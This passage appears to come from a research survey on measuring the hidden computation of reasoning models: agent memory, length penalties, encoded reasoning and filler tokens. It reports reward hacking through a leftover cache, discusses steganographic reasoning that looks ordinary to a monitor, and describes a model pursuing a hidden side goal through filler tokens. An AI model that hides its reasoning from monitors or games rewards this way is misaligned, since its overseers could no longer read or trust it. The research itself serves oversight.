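An agent can use anything it can change and later observe as memory, not just a dedicated notebook. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) cites research on slime moulds, which use an external spatial memory to find their way. A language model may use its program environment as memory. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026), variables and intermediate results persist between tool calls, so the model can extend an earlier calculation without repeating it.

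The stored result may also come from work the agent did not do. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes tasks in which the model had to rebuild features that had been removed from a codebase. The model found a leftover cache from a type checker, a program that checks whether code uses its data consistently. It worked out the cache's format and recovered a deleted function's signature, which specifies the function's inputs and output. Cursor treats this as reward hacking. For someone measuring computation, it means useful results may be in files that nobody thought of as the agent's notes.

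### Composer's self-summaries

Composer's self-summaries are a deliberate use of external memory. A long coding task can produce more text than fits in the model's context. Cassano and Rush, in *Training Composer for longer horizons*, describe how the harness deals with this:

1. The model works until its context reaches a fixed length.
2. The harness asks it to summarize the context.
3. The model thinks about what to keep and writes a summary.
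4. It continues from the summary, together with a record of its plan and remaining tasks.

During training, every token in the chain, including those in the summaries, receives the final reward. This makes summaries that lead to good solutions more likely and ones that lose important information less likely.

In one example, an early version of the model spent 170 turns adapting the video game Doom to run on a simulated processor. It summarized more than 100,000 tokens of context in about 1,000. The plain-language summary gives the causes of several errors, their fixes, and a list of what to try next. In one entry, the model recorded that the program kept ending in its "abort" routine without writing an image, so it could start its next attempt by looking for whatever triggered the abort.

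The context after that summary contains about 99 percent less text than before, but the model had already done all the work behind the summary, so token counts have to cover the whole chain. The summary does save some computation, because each later forward pass has less text to process.

The content of the summaries clearly affects the result. Cassano and Rush compared Composer's trained summaries with summaries from a long, carefully written prompt. The harness triggered a summary at either 40,000 or 80,000 tokens. The trained summaries halved the error that summarizing caused and used a fifth as many tokens. But this isn't evidence of displacement under a runtime penalty, because the context limit is a hard cap and Cursor built the summaries to get around it.

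### When reuse is a true saving

Suppose an agent carries out ten tasks, each in its own episode. Each task takes 10,000 tokens, of which 6,000 go into an intermediate result and 4,000 into the rest. Now let the agent work out the intermediate results in an earlier episode and store each one in a note of 200 tokens. Every later episode then takes 4,200 tokens, including 200 for reading the note. (Reading a token usually takes less computation than writing one, but the example counts them equally.)

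The total depends on whether the tasks need ten different results or all need the same one:

| | No notes | Ten results, each used once | One result, used ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the earlier episode | 0 | 62,000 | 6,200 |
| Tokens in each later episode | 10,000 | 4,200 | 4,200 |
| Total tokens | 100,000 | 104,000 | 48,200 |

The later episodes are 58 percent shorter in both cases. With ten different results, the agent has only done the work sooner, and storing and reading the notes adds 4,000 tokens. With one shared result, the total token count falls by more than half.

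More generally, let W be the tokens needed to work out a result, s the tokens to store it and r the tokens to read it each time. Storing the result for n uses saves tokens if

W + s + nr < nW

With the numbers above, storing a result saves work from the second use onward. If the agent also has to check whether an old note is still correct, r includes that check, and a result that is quick to recompute may not be worth storing.

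If the developer scores every episode separately, an agent has no incentive to write notes for later episodes, because writing a note lowers the current episode's score and the benefit goes to another. Sharing a reward across episodes, as the parts of a Composer task do, creates that incentive. If a developer then penalized tokens only in the later episodes, training would favour doing as much work as possible in the earlier ones.

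### When a price on tool calls brings reasoning back

Runtime penalties can also move work from tools into written reasoning. Suppose a model can solve part of a problem with either a 100-token tool call or 1,500 tokens of written arithmetic. A length penalty of 0.1 per thousand tokens is 0.01 for the call and 0.15 for the arithmetic. If the developer adds a penalty of more than 0.14 per call, the arithmetic has the smaller total penalty, even though it takes fifteen times as many tokens. The arithmetic is probably also less accurate, given how much Tong and colleagues' models gained from the interpreter.

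The survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) describes one such method, OTC-PO, which adds a tool-use penalty to the training objective to remove redundant calls without making answers less accurate. According to *CARE-PO* (2026), OTC-PO compares each attempt with the correct attempt at the same problem that used the fewest calls, and this reference point drifts as the model changes. For example, if the correct attempts use two, three and five calls, the reference is two. If the model later gets the problem right once without any calls, perhaps by a lucky guess, the reference drops to zero.

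*CARE-PO* also mentions proposals to reward individual tool calls, to keep models from cutting useful calls along with useless ones. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that a strong penalty early in training may teach a model to avoid tools before it has explored them enough to learn when they help.

But tool calls can fall without an increase in written reasoning. *AdaTIR* (2026) trains a model to adjust its tool use to the difficulty of the problem, and reports 22.1 to 97.6 percent fewer calls with competitive accuracy. The model was also more accurate than the baseline when neither could make calls. The researchers conclude that it had internalized abilities that previously depended on tools, which would be a learned improvement rather than displacement. However, a model that wrote out more of its calculations could show the same call counts and accuracy. Distinguishing the two requires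 checking whether the number of written tokens rose on the problems where the calls disappeared.

### How to check each place

A useful log counts tokens separately in the thinking block, final answer, executable code, comments, other text in tool calls, and stored notes. It should also record tool output and notes that the model reads back, because both supply results that the model isn't generating at that point. The totals have to include every context in a chain of summaries, any other models that the agent calls, and the earlier episodes that produced its notes. Programs can also contain prose in long text strings and commands that only print text, so the count should cover these too.

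*Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) penalizes steps that repeat a command, do nothing, or run a command with constant output. This is meant to stop agents from faking work to satisfy an AI judge, for instance by rerunning the same test to look as if they had tried several fixes. The same rules could automatically flag some commands that may contain reasoning, but someone would still have to read the text. As with reflection words, penalizing the flagged steps would probably make them less informative, so it is better to only log them.

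To test whether code comments carry reasoning, the experimenter has to remove them while the agent is still working, because a finished program runs the same way without them. Deleting each suspected comment from the context before the next turn tests whether later turns depend on it. The model wrote the rest of that tool call with the comment in context, so the experimenter also needs to cut the call off at the comment and have the model write the rest again without it. As a control, the experimenter should remove ordinary comments of similar length in the same way. If accuracy falls only when the suspected comments are removed, they were probably carrying part of the reasoning. If accuracy holds but the thinking block grows, the model has moved that reasoning back into the thinking block.

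**Wiping or swapping notes** shows what an agent gets from its memory. The experimenter runs the same episode several times and changes only the notes:

| Notes | What the run can show |
|---|---|
| The agent's own | The normal token count and accuracy |
| None | How much the agent has to work out again |
| Notes of equal length from an unrelated task | Whether the content matters |
| The agent's own, with one result changed | Whether the agent relies on that result |

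If an agent normally needs 4,200 tokens but needs 10,000 after the experimenter wipes its notes, the notes were saving it 5,800 tokens in that episode. The experimenter should also count the tokens used to write the notes. Wiping has to include saved variables, caches and summaries, or the agent may recover the result from there. If the experimenter instead changes a stored result and the change carries through to the final answer, the agent used that result without working it out again.

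An agent may also do worse without notes because it has lost facts, such as where a file is. Restoring the facts but not the conclusions helps separate the effect of losing facts from the effect of losing conclusions. In the Doom example, the experimenter would restore the list of file paths but leave out the causes of the errors.

**Recording what called programs do** means logging their running time, the number of processes they start, and any calls to other models. The experimenter can check whether the final answer appears in a program's output, and can also ask the model to trace the same program without running it, as Tong and colleagues did. If accuracy falls sharply, the interpreter was doing computation that the token count did not include.

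## Checking whether shorter reasoning is leaner, denser or encoded

After training with a length penalty, a language model sometimes writes less reasoning without moving the rest into the answer, a tool call or a stored note. It may have stopped writing text it never needed, started writing the same steps in fewer tokens, or started doing in a single forward pass what it used to write out. Removing unneeded text saves computation and leaves the reasoning as readable as before. Denser text can be harder to follow, and nobody can read steps that happen inside a forward pass.

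### One length penalty in full

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, describe one of the first length penalties for reasoning models. During training, the model answers each problem several times, and each response earns

reward = correct × (1 − α × σ(z))

z = (length − average length) / standard deviation of length

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average and standard deviation come from the correct responses to the same problem. The sigmoid function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose α is 0.2 and the correct responses to a problem average 2,000 tokens, with a standard deviation of 500:

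| Response | z | σ(z) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1,500 tokens | −1 | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Correct, 2,500 tokens | 1 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Correct, 10,000 tokens | 16 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Wrong, any length | – | – | 0 |

A correct response always earns a higher reward than a wrong one, so the model gains nothing by giving up quickly. The penalized length includes the final answer, so moving reasoning out of the thinking block doesn't reduce the penalty.

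The penalty per token depends on the problem. Near the average length, 100 extra tokens lower the reward by about 0.01 in this example. On a harder problem where the standard deviation is 5,000 tokens, they lower it by only 0.001. The penalty also changes during training, because the average falls as responses get shorter, and a length that used to be short becomes ordinary. The pressure to shorten responses continues as long as correct responses to the same problem differ in length.

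Arora and Zanette applied this penalty to two small reasoning models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, for 100 training steps on 3,200 mathematics problems. With α at 0.1, the larger model's responses to MATH500, a standard set of mathematics problems, shrank by 36 percent, from about 4,000 tokens to 2,600, and accuracy fell by 2.2 percent. With α at 0.2, its responses shrank by 27 percent on AIME 2024, where accuracy fell by 4 percent, and by 83 percent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems.

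Not all of this reduction comes from the penalty. Responses to MATH500 and AIME also became shorter without a penalty (α = 0), and Arora and Zanette traced this to a bias in common training software, which divides the loss by response length. When they removed the bias, training without a penalty no longer changed the length. This is another reason to compare a penalized model with one trained at α = 0 rather than with the original model.

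Another detail of the training method can override α. GRPO divides each response's advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the group average, by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose every response to a problem is correct and the rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1. The shortest response then has a normalized advantage of

(α/2) / (α/√12) = √3 ≈ 1.73

The α cancels out, so on such problems a weak penalty has the same effect as a strong one. When Arora and Zanette included this step, length and accuracy both dropped sharply. They left it out of their main experiments.

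They also prove that, under idealized conditions, the penalty does not reduce accuracy. The proof assumes that the model can learn any distribution of responses to each problem and that every problem has a correct response. The best model then always gives the shortest correct response. But if a bare answer counts as a response, the shortest correct response contains no reasoning. The proof therefore describes a model that stores all its answers in its weights. In practice, a model does not get close to this because it cannot solve many problems in one forward pass.

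The accuracy losses may not mean that the model lost useful reasoning. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, blame such losses on poor optimization. They cut responses off at a maximum length, rather than penalizing each token, and improved other parts of the training. Their models wrote over 70 percent fewer tokens and were more accurate than all earlier baselines. The timing of a penalty may matter too. *Efficient RL Training for Reasoning Models via Length-Aware Optimization* (2025) reports that a length reward early in training shortened responses drastically but disrupted the model's exploration, which hurt its performance.

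### How much of the text is waste

The clearest evidence that some reasoning is wasted comes from an experiment that involved no training. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, made a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model much less likely to write words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively". On MATH500, this shortened responses by about 1,000 tokens each with little loss in accuracy, on both easy and hard problems.

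The model's weights did not change, so it could not have learned a denser style or become better at solving problems in one pass. It might have expressed some of the same doubts in other words, but it still wrote much less. Most of the missing text was probably unnecessary, at least for this small model on this kind of problem.

Ding and colleagues also found a reason why a model might write so many unnecessary checks. When they inserted one "wait" into each of 100 responses that did not contain the word, the model became about 100 times more likely to write it again over the next 20 positions. One doubt can therefore lead to a series of others, and some responses ran out of space before reaching an answer. Wrong responses also contained twice as many of these words as correct ones, but this is weaker evidence because hard problems probably lead to both more doubts and more errors.

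Two recent training methods suggest ways to locate waste within a response. *Correct, Concise and Complete* penalizes only the tokens after the first correct answer. Those tokens can't have helped the model find that answer, though they may have kept the model from abandoning it. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* estimates how much each step raises the model's probability of giving the correct answer. A step that raises this probability from 20 to 60 percent is clearly useful. A step that leaves it at 60 percent may be waste, or it may prepare for a later step. For example, defining a variable doesn't make the correct answer more likely until the model uses the variable.

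A penalty can also remove text that the model needed. In *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, Luc Feron and a co-author trained Qwen3-4B with Arora and Zanette's penalty. In one test, they asked the model to count the spelling mistakes in a 2,500-token text that contained one. The original model repeated every word and was right 94 percent of the time. After training with α at 0.4, it was right 84 percent of the time, and in half of the wrong responses it had checked whole paragraphs at once. When the researchers asked it to think step by step, it went back to checking each word.

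This looks like lost computation, since accuracy fell and nothing suggests that the checking happened elsewhere. The drop is only moderately certain because each model made about 100 attempts. But it shows why accuracy on mathematics problems is not enough, as the same model was about as accurate on AIME 2025 as before.

### Fewer tokens, fewer passes

A dense chain of thought can contain everything a longer one does but allow less serial computation. In the A5 task (the ball under the cups) with 240 moves, recording one of the 60 arrangements takes log₂ 60, or about 5.9 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 150,000 can hold up to 17.2 bits, enough for two arrangements but not three.

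| What the model writes | Tokens | Arrangements recorded | Moves per forward pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short phrase of 5 tokens after each move | 1,200 | 240 | 0.2 |
| One token after each move | 240 | 240 | 1 |
| One token for every two arrangements | 120 | 240 | 2 |
| One token after every 30 moves | 8 | 8 | 30 |

The first three chains contain the same intermediate results, but the number of passes falls from 1,200 to 120. In a model with 40 layers, this reduces the successive layers of computation from 48,000 to 4,800. The reduction is harmless if the extra passes only spelled out results the model already had, but the model will start making mistakes if it needed them to work out each move.

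The last chain leaves out most of the intermediate results, so the model has to work out 30 moves within each pass. Someone who knows what the eight tokens mean could read them and still not see most of the reasoning. A chain can therefore be sparse without being encoded. Such a chain may also be hard to learn, as He and colleagues found when their small networks wrote down only some of the arrangements.

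*ORION* (2025) describes an attempt to make reasoning denser by training models to use Mentalese, a compact symbolic language based on the theory that people think in short symbolic units. Training on examples alone made the models substantially less accurate than the original. The researchers then used reinforcement learning with a bonus for shorter correct responses. The initial loss of accuracy suggests that a compact notation takes practice, but because the researchers chose the notation themselves, the results don't show whether a length penalty would lead a model to invent one.

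A model may also skip written steps and do that work in the forward pass, without any change in notation. In *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025), a length penalty shortened the responses of a 7-billion-parameter model much more than those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The larger model could lose 90 percent of its reasoning on grade-school problems and still answer correctly. The researchers think the problems were too simple for it. That could mean the text was unnecessary from the start, or that training taught the model to do several steps per pass, which a larger model can probably do more easily. The reduction in tokens fits both explanations.

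### Encoded reasoning and disguised reasoning

A reader who sees encoded reasoning, such as a page of private abbreviations, knows at once that something is missing. Steganographic reasoning is more dangerous because it looks like ordinary text about something else, so the reader has no reason to look further.

Neither is the same as an unfaithful chain of thought, which gives reasons that did not produce the answer. Schulz and colleagues also distinguish steganographic reasoning from steganographic messaging, in which a model hides information it already has but doesn't compute with it. They found that models readily learned encoded reasoning but mostly failed to learn steganographic reasoning, except on one convenient task.

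Arora and Zanette's length penalty treats the two kinds differently. In the earlier example, the average was 2,000 tokens, the standard deviation was 500 and α was 0.2. With those values, a correct response earns 0.98 if it uses abbreviations and takes 1,000 tokens, but 0.80 if it is disguised and the cover text brings it to 4,000. Training would therefore favor abbreviations over disguise.

This deterrent is limited because the penalty can never exceed α. If another part of training lowers the score by 0.5 whenever a monitor flags the reasoning, a length penalty of at most 0.2 cannot outweigh the benefit of avoiding a flag. The penalty also barely changes between long responses. In the example, going from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens lowers the reward by less than 0.004, so a model that already writes very long responses could add a disguise with almost no extra penalty.

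Length penalties could also eventually help a model disguise its reasoning. A model that has to choose every word carefully to save space may become better at choosing words for other purposes, including how they look to a monitor. But a longer text has more places to hide information. We can't determine from the reward formula which effect is larger, because it describes which responses get more reward, not which skills the model learns.

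If penalties do favour terse text over disguise, a larger α should make the steps in a chain of thought harder to restate, but the text should still clearly be about the problem. Researchers could test this by training copies of a model with several values of α, including 0, and giving their chains of thought to readers who don't know which copy wrote them. The readers would restate each step and say which problem it belongs to.

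### What changes when only the penalty changes

Feron's experiments come close to this design. The researchers trained copies of the same model with different values of α, so differences between the copies are good evidence of the penalty's effect. They measured faithfulness but not whether people could follow the text. They saw no degenerate behaviour, even though they cut Qwen3-4B's output to about 15 percent of its original length.

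The test used multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to one option, such as a Stanford professor's opinion. When the model switched to the hinted answer, its chain of thought counted as faithful if it gave the hint as a reason. Faithfulness rose with the strength of the penalty in all three models tested.

Shorter chains may already have been more faithful before training, so the penalty may have increased faithfulness partly by making them more common. The researchers calculated how faithful the original model would have been if its responses had been as short as the penalized model's. For the strongest penalty, this didn't account for 59 percent of the increase, and they don't know what did.

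Other researchers report the opposite result. According to *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, Arora and Zanette found that their penalty made models less faithful, but they measured faithfulness by searching for keywords such as "professor". A keyword search counts a model as faithful even if it mentions the professor's opinion and then says that it must think for itself. When Feron and the co-author applied their stricter definition to the same models, faithfulness increased. NeuronFeed's *Length penalties in AI reasoning models reduce transparency without stopping bias* summarizes another study, in which compressed chains mentioned misleading hints 7 to 35 percentage points less often, although the hints influenced the answers almost as much as before. That study apparently counted mentions too, so the two findings may be compatible. Fewer mentions would still be a loss for someone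 who monitors a model's reasoning, because a mention at least alerts the reader to the hint.

Some omissions from a model's answer don't show up in its chain of thought. In another of Feron's tests, the model had to move one function out of a block of code and return the complete result. The most heavily penalized model made the important changes but often left out the unchanged functions that came later. Its chain of thought was readable but did not contain the decision to leave them out, and a second language model that read it could not predict the omission.

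None of these results shows that a length penalty makes reasoning illegible. Schulz and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which encoded reasoning emerged during reinforcement learning, but the pressure to encode came from a monitor that penalized certain text. To isolate the effect of a length penalty, an experiment would have to vary the penalty while keeping any such monitor the same.

### Checks on the text itself

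Suppose a penalized model is as accurate as before but writes half as many tokens. Four checks can help to find out why:

| Check on the penalized model | Waste removed | Same steps, denser text | Steps moved into the forward pass | Encoded reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer without written reasoning | As accurate as before training | As accurate as before training | More accurate than before training | As accurate as before training |
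| Change one written value | Error carries through | Error carries through | Little effect if the model no longer uses the value | Error carries through if the change affects the real content |
| Paraphrase in plain language | Accuracy holds | Accuracy holds if every value survives | Accuracy holds | Accuracy falls |
| Cut the chain short | Accuracy falls sooner than before training | Accuracy falls sooner than before training | Accuracy falls less than before training | Accuracy falls |

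Real models will often show a mixture. Checking the first row requires a no-CoT baseline for the original model, the penalized model and a model trained with α at 0. Suppose all three solve 80 percent of a set of problems with written reasoning. If the penalized model solves 60 percent without it and the other two solve 30 percent, the penalty has probably moved some of the work into the forward pass. If the penalized model also solves only 30 percent, it still needs the written reasoning.

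But a baseline on complete problems can miss a partial shift. A model that used to write down every move of the cups may learn to write down every third one. It still can't follow 240 moves in a single pass, so its accuracy on the whole problem without written reasoning stays at chance. The experimenter should also test short problems with one, two, three or more moves to find the number at which accuracy without written reasoning begins to fall. If that number rises from one to three, the model has learned to do more in each pass.

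The baseline is also needed to judge text that looks like successful reasoning. In some of Schulz and colleagues' tests, models wrote the first few intermediate values correctly and then fell to chance accuracy. The researchers think the models worked out those first values internally and used the text only to record them. Correct values alone therefore don't show that the model used the text to compute them.

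Changing a written value directly tests whether the model uses it. Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 and writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68. The experimenter changes 68 to 78, deletes everything after it, and lets the model continue. If the model answers 418, it used the written value. If it answers 408, it either recalculated the value or never needed it. The model may also notice the mistake and correct it in writing. The experimenter should count those responses separately, because the model was still relying on the written text.

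Schulz and colleagues used this test on models that had learned to compute through their written text. After the first three or four values, none of the models recovered the correct sequence. Most continued from the false value, and the others produced values that fitted neither sequence. The researchers consider this good but not conclusive evidence that the models were reading their own text. The model would rarely write a false value itself, so the test shows which one the model follows when its text and its internal calculation disagree. It doesn't rule out an internal calculation when the two agree.

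Paraphrasing tests whether the model relies on the exact wording of its reasoning or only on the meaning. A second model rewrites part of the chain in plain language, keeping every number and conclusion, and the first model continues from there. The experimenter has to remove any sentence that states the final answer, or the model can copy it. If accuracy falls much more for the penalized model than for the one trained with α at 0, the original wording probably contained information that the paraphrase lost.

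That does not prove encoding, because the second model may have misunderstood an abbreviation and dropped a value, so someone should compare the two versions by hand. A paraphrase can also be much longer than a terse original, which gives the model more positions at which to compute, so the two should be kept about the same length. If neither a person nor another model can paraphrase the text, the check has failed, but the failure shows that the text is not readable.

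The experimenter can find where the chain stops being useful by cutting it off after a quarter, half and three quarters of its length and asking for an answer each time. Suppose the original model writes 4,000 tokens but is just as accurate when stopped at 2,600. Its last 1,400 tokens were probably waste, and a penalty that brings the average down to 2,600 may have removed only those. If the original model is much less accurate at 2,600 tokens than the penalized model, the penalty has done more than shorten the ending. It may have removed waste from the middle, made the text denser or moved steps into the forward pass. The no-CoT baseline can help distinguish between these.

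As with NO-THINK responses, the interruption itself may lower accuracy. To measure this effect, the experimenter can ask the question again with the complete chain and the same request for an immediate answer. If the model then answers correctly but still fails when the chain is cut short, the missing part was contributing something, which may have been extra time to compute rather than the content of the words. Replacing the missing part with text that has no content can separate these two explanations.

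## Checking for computation behind filler tokens

If accuracy recovers when dots replace the missing part of a shortened chain of thought, the model needed the extra positions more than the words. The same kind of test can show whether a model could keep computing after a penalty removes its readable reasoning.

### How a position with only a dot can do work

A transformer runs every token through all of its layers, including meaningless filler such as dots. Before the first layer, the activations at a dot encode only that it is a dot and its position in the text. Attention can then copy information from the question into that position, and the layer's MLP can calculate with it. Attention can then copy the result to the position where the answer begins. Because each dot has a different position, the model can use different dots for different parts of a problem.

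A result at a dot, however, can only move to higher layers at later positions, so it soon runs out of layers, whereas a written result can return to the first layer. *Think before you speak* (Goyal, Ji and colleagues, 2023) compares written reasoning with filler for a model with L layers and M extra tokens. Written reasoning allows roughly M × L operations in a row, while filler allows only L, although the model can do more in parallel at each layer. With 100 tokens and 60 layers, that is 6,000 successive operations compared with 60.

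Pfau and colleagues built a task called 3SUM that suits this kind of parallel work. The network receives a list of numbers and has to decide whether any three of them add up to zero, adding each digit separately and ignoring carries. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do. With one dot for each pair of numbers, a network can solve the task in three stages:

1. At each dot, one layer adds up a pair, such as 10 + 73 = 83.
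2. The next layer looks for a third number that brings the sum to zero, in this case 27.
3. At the answer position, attention checks whether the search succeeded at any of the dots.

No pair has to wait for the result of another, so the network can process them all at once.

### Early tests with dots and pause tokens

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether the extra tokens alone explain why chain of thought helps. They replaced a 175-billion-parameter assistant model's reasoning on eight sets of multiple-choice questions with rows of dots, which they varied in length up to that of the model's longest chains of thought. Accuracy did not rise on any of the eight sets, and it fell slightly on some.

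This is weaker evidence against filler than it appears. On six of the eight sets, even written reasoning raised accuracy by less than five percentage points, and on a seventh it lowered accuracy, so there was little improvement for the dots to match. On the remaining set, which contained algebra problems, written reasoning raised accuracy from 28 to 43 percent, but algebra problems often require steps that build on each other, which is the kind of work filler helps with least. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, ran similar experiments in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* (2023) and found no benefit from filler for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2.

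Pfau and colleagues then showed that small transformers, with 34 million parameters, can learn to use dots to solve 3SUM. With lists of 12 numbers, the networks were 100 percent accurate with dots and 66 percent without them. The lower score is close to guessing, even though the networks without dots trained for five times as long. With lists of six numbers, the networks could learn the task with or without dots.

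To check that the dots were contributing, the researchers froze a trained network except for its last attention layer, then retrained that layer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots, reaching 98 percent with about 60 percent of the original 184 dots. The retrained layer might have been solving the problem by itself, so they repeated the procedure on an easier version of the task that needs no dots. On that version, 2 percent of the dots were enough for perfect accuracy. The dots therefore seem to matter only when the problem is too hard to solve without them.

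The networks learned this only from suitable examples. Half of their training data contained written solutions that listed the sum of every pair, which showed them how to split the problem into parallel parts. When the researchers trained networks on dots alone, accuracy stayed at about 71 percent, no better than without dots. When they used written solutions in which later steps depended on earlier results, as in most human reasoning, eight of nine networks failed to benefit from dots, and the ninth hardly needed them.

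Goyal and colleagues added a special pause token to a language model's vocabulary. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on ordinary text with pause tokens inserted at random, making up 10 percent of each sequence, but did not train it to predict them. They then trained it on nine separate tasks, with 10 or 50 pauses between question and answer. It did better than an ordinary model on eight. The largest gain was 18 percentage points, on a reading comprehension task, while accuracy on school mathematics rose only from 7.5 to 8.5 percent.

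When the researchers added pauses only in the later stage of training, the gains were smaller and less common, and accuracy in mathematics fell. Putting periods in front of an ordinary model's answers did not help. The researchers suspect that ordinary training biases a model towards quick computation, and that later training doesn't easily undo this. Ten pauses worked best for mathematics, and with 50 the model did no better than one without pauses.

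### What larger models gain without special training

More recent models can benefit from filler without being trained to use it. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) summarizes tests by Ryan Greenblatt on commercial models, including versions of Gemini and Claude. With 300 counting tokens before the answer, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions rose from 18 to 34 percent. A three-hop question requires the model to recall three facts in sequence, using each to identify the next.

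Outside researchers cannot see the activations of these closed models, so Brauer and colleagues studied two large open ones, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Each prompt contained a question, some filler and a request for the answer, along with five worked examples in the same format. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. The next table shows how the best filler changed accuracy.

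| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | The age at which Mozart died plus 93 | 54% → 72% | – |
| Two-fact addition | The atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letter position | The last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

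(Kimi K2 received an easier version of the equations, so the two figures in the last row are not comparable.)

With counting filler, 135 of DeepSeek V3's 1,500 answers on two-fact addition changed from wrong to right, but many others changed from right to wrong, so the net gain was small.

Dots, counting sequences and the alphabet all worked about equally well as filler. Accuracy rose with filler length, then levelled off, and began to fall at very great lengths. Filler before the question gave no benefit, which fits the explanation above. In these models, attention only reaches back to earlier tokens, so positions before the question cannot receive information from it.

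Performance on one-fact addition was about ten percentage points lower with scrambled sequences of numbers or letters than with ordered ones, though still better than with no filler. Both kinds of sequence provide the same number of positions, so that number alone does not determine the gain. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the filler must not disrupt the model.

The ability also varies between models of similar size. Qwen 3 480B improved only from 43 to 47 percent on letter positions and did not improve on addition.

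In all these tests, the researchers put the filler in the prompt. They also tested whether Kimi K2.5, a later version trained to reason in writing, could write its own filler. They gave it examples that contained filler and told it not to reason in words. It followed the format in 71 percent of 1,300 attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on systems of equations was 29 percent without filler, 39 percent with 25 dots and 46 percent with 25 counting tokens.

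These figures leave out attempts that did not follow the format, mostly because the model skipped the filler and answered directly. If it tended to do this on harder problems, the comparison would exaggerate the benefit. But the gain was about the same, from 31 to 46 percent, when the researchers supplied the filler, so the exclusions are unlikely to explain most of the gain.

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, found a much less regular pattern. They tried 17 kinds of filler on Qwen3-235B. When the model multiplied four-digit numbers, two kinds of filler, random numbers and the digits of pi, lowered accuracy if the prompt contained no worked examples but raised it if the prompt contained ten. Every kind of filler helped when the model had to count the variables in a piece of code, but none helped on arithmetic with several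 steps. Across 13 models, the largest gain was 13 percentage points.

Claude Opus 4.5 was also given a second, hidden goal of satisfying a modular arithmetic rule while doing its main task. With filler tokens, it could satisfy the rule without losing accuracy on the main task. Extra token positions can therefore support work on something other than the question the model appears to be answering.

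### Evidence from inside the model

A gain in accuracy does not show what happens at the filler positions, because the filler might change how the model treats the prompt, for example by making the examples more prominent. Brauer and colleagues looked for more direct evidence in attention, the values the activations contain, and the effects of exchanging those activations.

Without filler, the answer position in a middle layer of DeepSeek V3 put up to about 16 percent of its attention on the question. With filler, this dropped to 3 or 4 percent, while the filler received 13 percent with ten dots and 18 percent with a hundred. The filler positions put 5 to 12 percent of their attention on the question. Information apparently passes from the question through the filler to the answer. However, attention only shows where information could have come from, so the answer might not depend on what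 passes through the filler.

**Decoded values.** The logit lens applies the model's final output step to the activations at one layer and position, as if the network ended there, to produce a ranking of tokens. In two-fact addition, the first atomic number appeared early in the filler, the second later, and their sum in the last layers just before the answer.

When the model gave a wrong answer, the two atomic numbers were usually still there but the sum was missing, so the model had looked up the numbers but failed to add them. For DeepSeek V3 with ten dots, the sum was among the top two numbers in 22 percent of correct cases and 2 percent of wrong ones.

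**Transplants.** For each token it processes, a transformer stores numbers that later positions can use through attention. Brauer and colleagues took pairs of questions such as "fact A plus 93" and "fact B plus 93". While the model answered the first question, they replaced the stored numbers at its filler positions with those from the second. With 100 dots as filler, the answer to the second question rose from 96th to 11th among the possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13 percent of cases.

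The same thing happened with systems of equations, where the model has to calculate the intermediate values instead of recalling them. The other question's answer rose from 236th to 15th place, and the model gave it in 6 percent of cases.

In two-fact addition with 50 dots, the researchers transplanted only the 12 positions where the logit lens had shown the first atomic number. This had 93 percent of the effect of transplanting all 53 filler positions, which include a few tokens besides the dots. The other 41 positions had little effect.

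The transplants are the best evidence that the answer depends on the contents of the filler positions. But they more often spoiled the original answer than replaced it with the other one, possibly because the model could still attend to the original question, which conflicted with the transplanted values. The filler is probably one of several routes to the answer.

Filler tokens can improve accuracy even when the model cannot use them to work on the question. Baherwani and colleagues prevented the filler positions from attending to anything before them, and Qwen3-235B still benefited from the filler on multiplication without worked examples. They suggest that the filler may have redistributed the model's attention or moved the answer to a more helpful position. An experimenter who measured only accuracy could mistake this gain for hidden reasoning.

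### Recovering the hidden values

To use the logit lens as described so far, an experimenter has to know which values to look for. Brauer and colleagues also developed a method that does not require this:

1. Record the activations at every layer and filler position.
2. Apply the logit lens to the second half of the layers. Subtract each token's average score across all questions, which removes tokens that appear regardless of the question.
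3. Add up the scores over all layers and positions, and keep the 50 highest tokens.
4. Give this list to another language model, without the question or the answer, and ask what the first model was thinking about.

One list began with the Chinese word for boron, followed by "Neptune", "filler" and "93". It also contained "5" and "Np", the chemical symbol for neptunium, a little further down. Boron's atomic number is 5 and neptunium's is 93, so the question was probably about their sum.

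With the better of two judge models, the method recovered the intermediate values in 82 to 94 percent of cases, depending on the task and the model tested. These figures include only questions the tested model answered correctly. A case counted as a recovery if the right value was among the judge's first two guesses or, for two-fact addition, if both values were. Without a judge, the values were among the top two tokens in 35 to 85 percent of cases.

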